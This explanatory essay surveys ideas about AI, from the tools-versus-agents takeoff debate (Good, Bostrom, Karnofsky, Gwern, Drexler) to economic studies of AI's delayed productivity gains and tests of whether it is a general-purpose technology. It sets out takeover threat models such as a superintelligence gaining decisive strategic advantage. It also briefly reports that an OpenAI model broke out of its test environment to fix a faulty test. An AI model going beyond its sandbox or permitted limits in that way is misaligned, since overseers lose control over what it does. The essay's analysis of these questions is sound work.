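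Kelly's farmer adds a motor to a pump and changes nothing else, as the owners of the first electric factories did. Ng's practical advice at Stanford suggests that AI needs more redesign than this. At software companies, a product manager usually sketched the screen and an engineer built it, but nobody can sketch how accurate a speech recogniser should be. Baidu's managers instead had to collect about 10,000 recordings that showed which accents and background noises mattered. For a chatbot, the manager and engineer wrote fifty sample conversations together. Hospitals had to digitise their records before AI could learn from them. These are all complementary investments, and they are the best reason in Ng's talk to expect delay, though he did not present them as one.

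The comparison with electricity fails most clearly over decisions, which AI systems can make and electricity cannot. Ng's examples in 2017 already included AI that helped Baidu decide who got a loan and AI that chose which cabbages to kill for a farm-robotics company run by his friends. Each of these systems repeatedly made one narrow choice for a purpose that people had set. Huang described something broader in 2025 when he called agents "essentially digital robots" that can "perceive, understand and plan", as Barchart's *NVIDIA AI factories more than clever marketing* reports. In June 2026 NVIDIA released a model that customers were using to run agents on long tasks, and the company still called its data centres AI factories. The electrical language describes how such a system gets its computing power, but not what the system will choose to do with it. To describe that, Huang used the language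 of robots and, increasingly, of staff.

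## Tools, services and agents in the early takeoff debate, 2012 to 2019

Decades before Ng compared AI with electricity, the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design its own successors. Later writers usually imagined this machine as an agent with its own goals and worried about what would happen to people who got in its way. Between 2012 and 2019, several people who took the idea seriously debated whether advanced AI had to be an agent.

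### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wanted this to happen, and wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he added that the machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought that somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century.

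Good's feedback loop doesn't require the machine to have goals. An engineering firm could run a design program, build whatever it proposed and then run the improved version, while rival firms did the same. Good's worry about docility, however, makes sense only if the machine might act on purposes of its own. He also wrote about a single first machine, so readers can easily picture all the later progress happening in one place.

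Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the argument more explicit. Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), give his basic model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls "crossover", the system supplies most of it. Suppose the system's intelligence is I, its effort is cI and recalcitrance is a constant R. Then dI/dt = cI/R, and intelligence doubles every (R/c) ln 2 years, which could be a week or a century. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, so the model must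 break down before then. Knowing that a system can improve itself is therefore not enough to predict how fast a takeoff would be.

Bostrom needed separate reasons to expect low recalcitrance. He suggested that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the whole internet, or that its developers might buy much more hardware. A reader commented under Grace's notes that developers would surely have used these easy improvements before reaching human level. The reader was right about the internet, because developers trained language models on much of the web when the models were still far less capable than people. Bostrom thought that a takeoff would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years), though he did not rule out decades.

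Grace was not convinced, and she used Google to show how far an organisation can be from crossover. If Google's staff spend 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches, making search 10 percent faster saves them 0.05 percent of their time, so their next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner.

Even a rapid takeoff would not necessarily put a machine in charge. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* treats it as a separate premise of Bostrom's that some superintelligent agent would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. A system can gain this advantage for itself only if it acts on goals. Otherwise, the advantage belongs to whoever operates it, which Bostrom also considered dangerous.

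The gains also have to stay within one project. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Grace pointed out that before crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which should therefore be improving about as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of world output even if its productivity rose ten-thousandfold.

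### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the assumption that advanced AI would be an agent. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that wanted to build a "Friendly" superintelligent agent, one whose goals were in reasonable harmony with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it. He thought switching on such an agent would lead to disaster with more than 90 percent probability, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory behind it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

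Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. In his account, an agent uses its data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, and then takes that action. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, because the software is not designed to bring about any particular journey. He distinguished tools from "oracles", usually imagined as agents locked in a box and allowed only to answer questions.

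The proposal assumes that a programmer can separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky thought this was true of nearly all existing software, so he expected that AI with general abilities would work as a tool by default. He also answered some objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. If people used it to improve its own design, they could set the process to stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce another tool.

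Karnofsky was less convincing about competition. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That is a fair criticism of the Singularity Institute, but in making it he conceded that tools might not remain the normal kind of AI without enforcement.

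A tool's advice might also be dangerous. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner who asks a tool how best to use their resources to achieve a goal. The most useful of those resources may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could recommend this without deceiving anyone, and a busy owner might agree. People could refuse, but they would then have to accept a worse plan.

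### Gwern's case for agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a broader case against tools in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he later updated. He argued that agents would be more useful than tools and better at learning.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose that a human originally took a fraction h of the time and that AI makes the rest s times faster. Then

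overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

The speed-up can never exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. Keeping the human also slows the process more, relative to full automation, as the AI improves. If the human's part originally took a tenth of the time, and AI could do that part s times faster too, the process with the human would run about half as fast as a fully automated one when s is 10, and about a hundred times slower when s is 1,000.

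Human supervision may also become less useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, but the humans still contributed by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, he writes, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

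Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had argued earlier that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, a claim Karnofsky found vague. Gwern's argument about learning built on this claim with many examples of systems that learned better because they could choose what to look at, how long to compute or which data to collect. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that had not occurred in human games.

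A learner that can choose its data can need far less of it. In a simple example, every point on a line from 0 to 1 is red up to an unknown boundary and blue beyond it. A learner that checks random points needs on the order of a thousand to locate the boundary to within a thousandth. A learner that chooses its points needs about ten, because it can check the middle of the remaining segment and discard half each time. In general, choosing the points reduces the number needed from roughly 1/ε to log₂(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

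Gwern also offered a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do anything a tool does, and sometimes acting will help. The proof depends on the agent having enough data to learn when to refrain.

These arguments rely on a rather broad definition of "agent". A program that chooses which photographs to train on takes actions in a sense, but it need not have plans for the world outside its training. Gwern's evidence about learning therefore does not show that the best systems will pursue the open-ended goals that worried Bostrom. The economic argument is stronger, because customers often want the whole job done, but it shows only that there will be pressure to remove people from the process. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents.

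### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) offered a different account of where general AI would come from. He began with AI research and development, which consists of many tasks, such as designing chips, testing algorithms and searching for better network designs. None of these requires a system that can do everything. If AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too, and progress will speed up.

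Drexler called the eventual result "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and one of the services develops new services. Bostrom had objected in 2014 that nobody could write special software for every job in a modern economy. Drexler replied that AI would write it. Together, the services could then be as general as any superintelligent agent, though no single service would be.

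He also distinguished learning a task from performing it. A person does both with the same brain, but a company can train a translation system, test it and release a version that never changes. Developers can then use information from thousands of users to release a better version. The system might contain more knowledge of history or chemistry than any human has, but its only task would still be translation.

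Drexler thought that a self-modifying agent with broad goals would offer "no compelling value", because services could supply what customers want, such as a spacecraft design or a proof. He accepted that competition would lead people to let AI make tactical decisions, where reaction time matters. He saw much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because they have higher stakes and leave people more time to evaluate advice.

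But people may want an agent for reasons that have little to do with what the economy needs. An investor might want a system that makes as much money as possible by any means it can find, and Drexler admitted that such "money-maximizers" pose particularly difficult problems. He also thought that people would probably build general-purpose agents unless somebody actively prevented it, because many people dream of building them and advanced services would make that easier. A collection of services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. In slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he described the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The prescriptive part matters because the model is safe only if developers keep to it.

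Drexler and Gwern disagreed less than their titles suggest. Drexler expected plenty of agents among his services, provided they were stable and had limited tasks. Many of Gwern's examples would fit that description.

### Why speed and agency seemed to go together

If AI is a tool, its effects depend on people adopting it, as electricity's did. An agent might act without anyone's permission. Bostrom's fastest takeoff scenario lasts minutes to days, which would leave no time to find customers. Karnofsky, however, doubted a sudden jump to general AI and thought increasingly capable tools might first change the world beyond recognition.

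Gwern uses Amdahl's law to connect autonomy and speed more precisely. Removing human approval gives a system more autonomy and also removes a delay. But how fast AI improves, how soon it affects the world and whether it acts on its own goals are still separate questions.

Drexler's services could bring rapid change without a superintelligent agent. He thought basic AI research could improve itself very quickly with little human guidance, while applications would need more guidance because developers have to find out what people want. He warned that ordinary harms such as crime and economic disruption might arrive sooner than expected. Customers would call on his services as needed, like the utility Kelly imagined, but the services could improve far faster than electricity did.

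One can also expect both agents and gradual change. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, Christiano considered AI systems that might steal or fight for resources but thought an abrupt shift in power was not too likely. He later developed a theory of slow takeoff. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Kelly objected to rapid progress by arguing that slower processes would soon hold back faster thinking. His objection applies to agents too, since they would also have to wait for clinical trials. Trading programs already act faster than any human could approve, and they have not set off a general takeoff.

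AI agents were widely used by 2026, which supports Gwern's economic prediction and counts against Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would be a tool by default. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives much the same reason that Gwern did: companies build agents because users want them. Gwern's claims about learning have a more mixed record. Language models gained much of their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, and developers then used trial and reward to make them better at acting. Drexler was right that companies would sell AI as a service and that agents would often work on bounded tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that a start-up's research system recently used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The task was limited and the proof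 could be checked, much as Drexler envisaged, but the system had to find the proof itself. Giving a model a limited task does not guarantee that it will stay within those limits, however. OpenAI's o1 model once broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

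## Why economists expected AI's gains to arrive late, 2017 to 2025

In 2017, economists were trying to explain why AI had not visibly raised productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave the best-known answer at a conference that September, which they published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. Software's error rate on ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labelled photographs, had fallen from over 30 percent in 2010 to 2.2 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for people. Yet American output per hour had grown by only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, down from 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries they checked. Solow had made much the same complaint about computers thirty years earlier.

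### Four explanations

The simplest explanation was false hopes, the possibility that AI might be less useful than its admirers thought. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recalled Marvin Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation. But they argued that even modest uses of existing technology could add up. If self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million drivers do the work of 3.5 million, American businesses could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million, a gain of 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percent a year over a decade. Automating 60 percent of call-centre jobs would add about another 1 percent. But together these gains come to less than 0.3 percentage points a year, and growth had slowed by 1.5 points. The case for optimism therefore depended mostly on inventions that AI had yet to prompt.

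Another possible explanation was mismeasurement, since people spend hours a day on free online services that barely register in economic statistics. But statisticians also missed many of the benefits of earlier inventions, and several studies had found the errors too small to explain the slowdown.

The gains might also be real but concentrated in a few firms, while others waste resources competing for them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often another's loss. Leading firms had pulled further ahead of average ones, but nobody had shown that the waste was large enough to cancel the gains.

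Brynjolfsson and colleagues preferred a fourth explanation, delay. A new technology takes time to spread, and complementary investment usually takes longer. They liked this explanation partly because it was the only one that allowed both the technologists and the statisticians to be right, though that is hardly evidence for it.

Their evidence was mostly historical. Besides David's dynamos, they cited online shopping, which many people in the late 1990s expected to transform retail. It made up 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10 percent almost two decades later. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had also found that the productivity gains from a firm's spending on computers kept growing for about seven years.

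They then checked whether slow productivity growth in one decade predicts slow growth in the next. In American data since 1948, growth in output per hour over one decade explained less than 1 percent of the variation in growth over the next. Recent stagnation was therefore a poor reason for pessimism about AI and no reason for optimism.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also claimed that the more restructuring a technology requires, the longer its full effects take to arrive. If so, the more AI will eventually change, the longer people should expect to wait, and predicting large changes from AI supports the view that it is an ordinary technology. Good had expected nearly the opposite. They disagreed about who would do the restructuring, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues had in mind managers and workers learning at the usual human pace.

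### The productivity J-curve

In a later paper, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the same three economists argued that a new general-purpose technology also distorts productivity figures. A firm's complementary investment in AI creates assets that last for years, such as trained staff and new procedures, but the national accounts largely leave them out. At first, the firm therefore seems to produce less with the same workers. When the new procedures start to raise output, the firm seems more efficient than it is, because the accounts don't count the procedures as an input.

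The economist Larry Summers suggested the comparison with a J, which economists already used for a country's trade balance after its currency falls. The curve dips, then climbs above its starting point. The productivity curve results from a kind of mismeasurement, as did the explanation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had rejected, but here the statistics miss investment by firms rather than benefits to consumers.

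Let K be a firm's stock of uncounted assets and r the amount each unit earns in a year. Let I be the year's new investment in such assets, z its price per unit, and Y measured output. Then

measured productivity growth − true productivity growth = (rK/Y) × growth rate of K − (zI/Y) × growth rate of I.

If r and z stay constant, this is the same as

(increase in what the hidden assets earn − increase in hidden investment) / Y.

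Suppose a firm makes $10 million of goods a year. Over four years it moves staff from production to $6 million worth of retraining and redesign. Each $1 million of finished redesign adds $0.2 million to output every year afterwards. The firm's workforce, equipment and true productivity stay the same.

| Year | Hidden investment ($m) | Hidden assets at start of year ($m) | Measured output ($m) | Measured productivity growth |
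|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9.0 | −10% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8.2 | −9% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8.6 | +5% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 10.0 | +16% |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 11.2 | +12% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 11.2 | 0% |

In year 2 the hidden assets earn $0.2 million more than the year before, but hidden investment rises by $1 million, so measured output falls by $0.8 million. In year 5 the assets' earnings again rise by $0.2 million and hidden investment falls by $1 million, so measured output rises by $1.2 million. By year 6 the statistics show the correct growth rate again, although the hidden assets are still earning.

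True productivity never changes in this example. The firm has used its own labour to build a new kind of equipment, and the equipment gives a decent return. The J-curve is therefore a correction to the statistics, and AI could produce a J-curve without raising true productivity growth.

### What the correction does to the figures

Nobody records hidden investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of assets its accountants left out. An earlier study had found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The 2018 draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* assumes a more cautious $10 for hardware and software. The published paper concludes that American total factor productivity, corrected for hidden investment, was 15.9 percent higher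 than the official level at the end of 2017.

In the draft, most of the correction came from software, because firms kept increasing their spending on it. The correction for research and development was close to zero. Firms had built up large hidden assets there too, but they had been investing steadily for decades, so the uncounted inputs and outputs roughly cancelled out.

The method assumes that investors price companies correctly, but a high share price can also reflect monopoly profits or a bubble. The draft's estimates of the hidden assets that go with research also vary a good deal from year to year as the stock market rises and falls. So I would treat 15.9 percent as a rough illustration of how large the error could be.

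The correction also makes the original puzzle worse. The draft puts official productivity growth at 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 0.40 percent from 2005 to 2017. The corrected rates are 2.53 and 0.85 percent, so the fall grows from 1.23 to 1.68 percentage points. Firms were making hidden investments after 2004, but they had also made them during the internet boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought it plausible that firms made about three or four dollars of hidden investment for every recorded dollar of AI investment. At that ratio, AI might have explained the shortfall in 2017 itself, but firms had spent far too little on it in earlier years to explain the shortfall then. AI therefore did not cause the slowdown, and the theory supports only the claim that a slowdown is compatible with large gains from AI later.

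### Redesigning the whole system

In their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb gave a more practical explanation for the delay. They treat AI as a way to make predictions at low cost. The easiest way to use a prediction is to insert it into one existing decision and change nothing else, which they call a point solution. A system solution changes many decisions that depend on each other, and they expect most of the large gains to come from these.

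Airports are one of their examples. Travellers can't be sure about traffic or security queues, so they arrive early, and airports have built large halls full of shops for them to wait in. An app that predicts the journey accurately would save a traveller some time, but the halls would remain. To get the full benefit, somebody would have to design a different kind of airport, which the present owners have a reason to resist because they earn money from people who are waiting. Better predictions can be hard to use even without such resistance. A shop that forecasts its sales more accurately will want to vary its orders more, which helps only if its suppliers can vary their deliveries.

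Some point solutions are valuable on their own. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an AI system at Google that adjusted a data centre's controls and cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent, apparently without any reorganisation. But cooling all the data centres in the United States cost only about $2 billion a year at the time, so even a saving this large would hardly have shown up in national productivity.

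*Power and Prediction* argues from examples, including the electrification of factories, so it can't establish how much of the economy needs redesigning. But it implies that new firms should do better with AI than old ones, because they have no existing system to dismantle.

### Losses in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson (2025), looked for J-curves inside individual businesses. They helped the Census Bureau write survey questions about AI and analysed data on about 28,500 factories in 2021. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017 and followed their growth to 2021. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly the kind Ng had described, such as cameras that find defects and software that forecasts sales. About 23 percent of American factories used some form of it in 2021.

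McElheran and colleagues gave each factory a score for its use of AI. Factories with higher scores produced more, but they also tended to be larger. After allowing for size, equipment, management and other technology, they found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity. When they compared each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017, the loss was about 2 percent.

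The researchers also estimated the loss by another method, which required something that affected a factory's use of AI but had no other connection with its productivity. They used whether the manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle to AI. Where managers did not name it, AI scores were 0.08 standard deviations higher and output per worker was about 6 percent lower. If the extra AI caused the whole gap, an increase of a full standard deviation would cut output per worker by more than half and total factor productivity by 44 percent.

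This estimate is fragile because the calculation multiplies the productivity gap by about twelve, including any part unrelated to AI. The researchers did test their assumption on job shops, which make small custom batches, and on firms with a single factory. In both groups, the manager's answer did not predict AI use and there was no significant productivity gap, which is consistent with their assumption. They also stress that the 44 percent applies only to factories whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample. The losses of 1 to 2 percent better reflect what happened to a typical early user.

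The losses seem to have come from real disruption as well as bad accounting. The same fragile method suggests that AI led factories to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. It also suggests that other factories belonging to the same firm became more productive, so losses at one site may overstate the loss to a large company as a whole.

Nearly all the productivity loss was in factories more than 25 years old. Adopting AI led them to drop some of the management routines that had made them productive, such as going over performance figures with ordinary workers. McElheran and colleagues estimate that dropping these routines lowered the old factories' productivity by 32 percent, compared with a total loss of 68 percent, so they attribute roughly half of the loss to it. But percentage losses compound, and on that basis the dropped routines explain only about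 a third.

These old factories do not fit the J-curve well. In the theory, productivity dips because a firm is building hidden assets, which later make up for the loss. Good management routines are also hidden assets, and these factories were losing them, so some of the lost output may never come back.

Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster between those years. For each standard deviation of AI use, their employment growth was 0.8 percentage points higher and their growth in sales per worker was 0.3 points higher. By a rough comparison, the average firm had regained only a small part of its earlier 2 percent loss. Young firms did much better, which is consistent with *Power and Prediction*. The estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years had already gained from AI between 2012 and 2017, while firms older than about 45 gained no extra productivity growth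 even after 2017. Firms expanding into new markets also lost less at the start. The post-2017 figures probably all overstate AI's benefits, since they leave out firms that closed.

### What would count against the theory

Economists still use delay to explain weak results. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) calls AI's minimal effect on overall productivity "to be expected" because adoption was still fairly low. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that we may be on the falling part of a J-curve. Both may well be right, but people could have said the same about a technology that was never going to work. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) points out that the J-curve makes a few years of national data hard to interpret. Evidence from managers is ambiguous too. In 2021, 28 percent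 of them said that having no use for AI was a reason they avoided or postponed it, but someone who believes in delay can reply that they had not yet imagined the right redesign.

Suppose the redesign in the worked example fails and the hidden assets never earn anything. Measured output is then $9 million in year 1 and $8 million in year 2, almost the same as in the successful firm. Measured productivity still grows by about 12 percent in year 4 and 11 percent in year 5, because the firm stops wasting labour on the project and returns those workers to production. The failed firm only gets back to $10 million, while the successful one reaches $11.2 million. A surge in productivity growth is therefore not enough to show that the investment paid off; productivity must rise above the level it would have reached without AI.

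Share prices can't show whether hidden investment is holding down measured productivity, because they also rise when investors overestimate AI. The method in *The Productivity J-Curve* would count that mistake as a hidden asset. It would be better to ask firms directly how much they spend on retraining and redesign. If they spend little, hidden investment can't explain their low measured productivity, although the gains might still come once firms begin that work.

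The most informative evidence would come from tracking firms, including those that later close, for many years after they adopt AI and comparing them with similar firms that did not. If the gains are merely late, the adopters should eventually move ahead. If AI doesn't work for them, they should at best catch up again, and many should abandon it. Testing the theory also requires a deadline, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not set in 2017. Their seven-year figure for computers would be a reasonable first choice. On that timetable, factories that were using AI by 2017 should have been clearly ahead by 2024, but the performance data that McElheran and colleagues analysed end in 2022.

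## Testing whether AI is a general-purpose technology, and what governance made of it, 2018 to 2024

Economists who expected AI's gains to arrive late usually assumed that AI was a general-purpose technology. Between 2018 and 2023, three groups of researchers tested this assumption against the usual definition, which requires wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions in the industries that adopt the technology. Large productivity gains would have been the clearest evidence, but nobody had found any, so the researchers used scientific papers, job advertisements and estimates of what AI could do.

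### A new way of inventing

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) asked whether AI was also the "invention of a method of inventing", Griliches's description of hybrid corn. Hybridisation gave breeders a way to produce many new varieties, each suited to a different locality. Optical lenses are another example. People used them directly in spectacles, but also in microscopes and telescopes, which let scientists study things nobody had seen before.

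A general-purpose technology does not always change how people invent. Robots that react to their surroundings, such as self-driving vehicles, might spread through much of the economy without changing research. Software for scanning the brain, by contrast, transformed neuroscience but has little use elsewhere. Cockburn and colleagues thought that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, could both spread widely and change research. The start-up Atomwise, for example, was using it to predict which molecules might work as drugs or pesticides. No drug found this way had reached the market by 2018.

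A better method of inventing could affect growth for much longer than a better product. Suppose AI makes everything an economy already does 30 percent more productive over thirty years. Growth is about 0.9 percentage points a year higher during that period, then returns to its earlier rate. Now suppose AI instead improves research, which had been raising productivity by 1 percent a year. If researchers become 30 percent more productive, research adds 1.3 percent a year, and the economy needs almost ninety years to gain the same extra 30 percent. If they become three times as productive, it needs about thirteen. AI's effects therefore arrive sooner through research only if the improvement in research is large. The example assumes that new ideas don't get harder to find and that firms use them at once.

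Cockburn and colleagues expected the growth from better research to outweigh AI's near-term effects on jobs and productivity. Laboratories might also adopt AI sooner than the rest of the economy, because there are far fewer of them to reorganise. But firms would still have to adopt whatever the laboratories invented.

To test their idea, Cockburn and colleagues sorted about 96,000 scientific publications on AI, from 1955 to 2015, into robotics, systems that follow explicit logical rules, and systems that learn. After 2009, papers on learning systems increasingly appeared outside computer science, in fields such as medicine and economics. The number of these papers more than doubled in seven years, and by 2015 they made up almost half of all publications on AI. The shift was much smaller in the 13,615 American patents the researchers collected. Robotics still led, and 71 percent of the patents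 concerned computer hardware and software.

This is decent evidence that learning systems were becoming general-purpose, at least in research, but weak evidence that they had changed how people invent, because a medical journal can publish many papers that use neural networks without medicine advancing any faster. Cockburn and colleagues claimed support only for the first point.

### What employers advertised for

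Many people were also calling blockchain, nanotechnology and 3D printing general-purpose technologies, usually just because interest in them was widespread. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) wanted a test that could tell these candidates apart without waiting decades for evidence. For *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, which the journal *Research Policy* published in 2023, they searched 202 million online job advertisements in the United States from January 2010 to October 2019 for 21 technologies that the consultancy Gartner had listed as emerging.

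They measured wide use with a Gini coefficient, which economists normally use to measure inequality. Here it is 0 if a technology's job advertisements are spread evenly across industries and 1 if they are all in one industry. To measure continuing improvement, they counted the research jobs that mentioned the technology and calculated the share of its jobs that were in research. To measure invention in other industries, they calculated a second Gini coefficient using only the research jobs.

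Six of the technologies, including machine learning, data science and "big data", often appeared in the same advertisements, so Goldfarb and colleagues used machine learning to represent all six. That left 16 technologies to rank. The table gives the 2019 ranks of eight of them, where 1 is the most favourable.

| Technology | Spread across industries | Number of research jobs | Share of jobs in research | Spread of research jobs |
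|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robotics | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Cloud computing | 3 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Telecommunications | 1 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| 3D printing | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Blockchain | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| CRISPR gene editing | 15 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Quantum computing | 16 | 13 | 8 | 15 |

Machine learning has the best overall record and is the only technology near the top in both the number and the share of research jobs. Like brain-scanning software, CRISPR had a high share of research jobs (71 percent) but demand from few industries.

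The share of research jobs is a doubtful measure, however. Technologies with a higher share tended to have fewer patents, while the other three measures showed the expected relationship. Research jobs are also an imperfect sign that a technology is improving because, as Goldfarb and colleagues point out, many scientists use microscopes without improving them.

The test shows that machine learning was a stronger candidate than the alternatives, but not that it had passed the threshold for a general-purpose technology, because nobody knows where that threshold is. The result also depends on timing. In 2010, employers posted only 7,255 jobs that mentioned machine learning, compared with 152,002 in 2019, and the same method would not have picked it out. Quantum computing could rise in the same way.

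Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose technology is probably the whole group of data technologies rather than machine learning alone. That is sensible, but it partly confirms Alexander Field's complaint that the category has no clear boundaries, because more technologies will qualify if each can be counted together with whatever usually accompanies it.

### Which tasks a language model could speed up

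The job advertisement data ended before large language models became successful. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked whether these models, the "generative pre-trained transformers" of the title, were general-purpose technologies in their own right. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes the best-known models. The fourth, Daniel Rock, had helped to develop the productivity J-curve.

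They started from O\*NET, an American database that describes 1,016 occupations as lists of tasks, 19,265 in all. Raters decided whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needed for each task, without any loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. They gave each task one of three labels:

- **No exposure:** the model could not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
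- **Direct exposure:** the model could do it through an ordinary chat window, as with translating a text or summarising a document of moderate length.
- **Exposure with added software:** the model alone was not enough, but the rater could easily imagine software built on it that would be. A tool that searches a company's own records is one example.

The raters had to imagine a model that could process about 2,000 words at a time and had no information from the past year unless somebody supplied it. Later models can process far more text, so the ratings are not a good guide to the limits of current AI.

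Eloundou and colleagues rated many tasks themselves, including those that clearly needed physical work. Contractors who had experience judging language models' answers for OpenAI rated most of the others. The contractors knew the models well but generally didn't know the occupations. GPT-4 also rated every task, using slightly different instructions.

The best-known results are that 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. Both figures count a task that needs added software as half a task, to allow for the extra investment. This weight is arbitrary, and the results depend heavily on it. According to the human raters, about 3 percent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the model alone. The figure rises to as much as 49 percent if tasks that need added software count in full.

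People and GPT-4 rated about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed. With added software, people rated 47 percent as exposed and GPT-4 rated 56 percent. On the human ratings, a worker would get about 8 percent more done with the model alone and 31 percent more with the software, by the formula for partial speed-ups that Gwern used. This assumes that all tasks originally took equally long and that exposed tasks now take exactly half as long. Most of the possible gain therefore depended on software that somebody still had to build.

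GPT-4 and the human raters agreed less than their similar totals suggest. They agreed on direct exposure for 81 percent of tasks, but two raters who each picked 15 percent of the tasks at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-4 labeled only about a third of the tasks that people considered directly exposed as such. Agreement was much better on whether a model could help when software was included, so the larger totals are better supported, at least as a record of what raters could imagine.

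Exposure was higher in better-paid occupations, and highest in jobs that involve a lot of writing or programming. When added software was taken into account, human raters judged every task of mathematicians and tax preparers to be exposed. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, among them dishwashers, stonemasons and athletes. The breadth of exposure is good evidence that language models could be useful almost everywhere people work with text.

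The study is less convincing when it argues that language models will prompt further inventions across the economy. Eloundou and colleagues base this on the large effect of added software, but the raters were imagining that software, and it is much easier to think of a legal research tool than to build one that lawyers trust. The study also does not predict when anyone will build or adopt such software.

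Exposure also does not show whether workers will lose their jobs or do them faster, since either can happen when a task takes less time. It leaves out the cost of the software, any new tasks that AI creates, and rules that require a person to decide. It may also be wrong to treat a job as a list of separate tasks, because if a nurse has to finish one task before starting another, speeding up the second may save no time.

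Eloundou and colleagues suggest that language models may become good enough to help write the software that makes them useful, which would make them easier to adapt. If models can do much of that programming, AI could meet every part of the definition of a general-purpose technology and still spread much faster than electricity did.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

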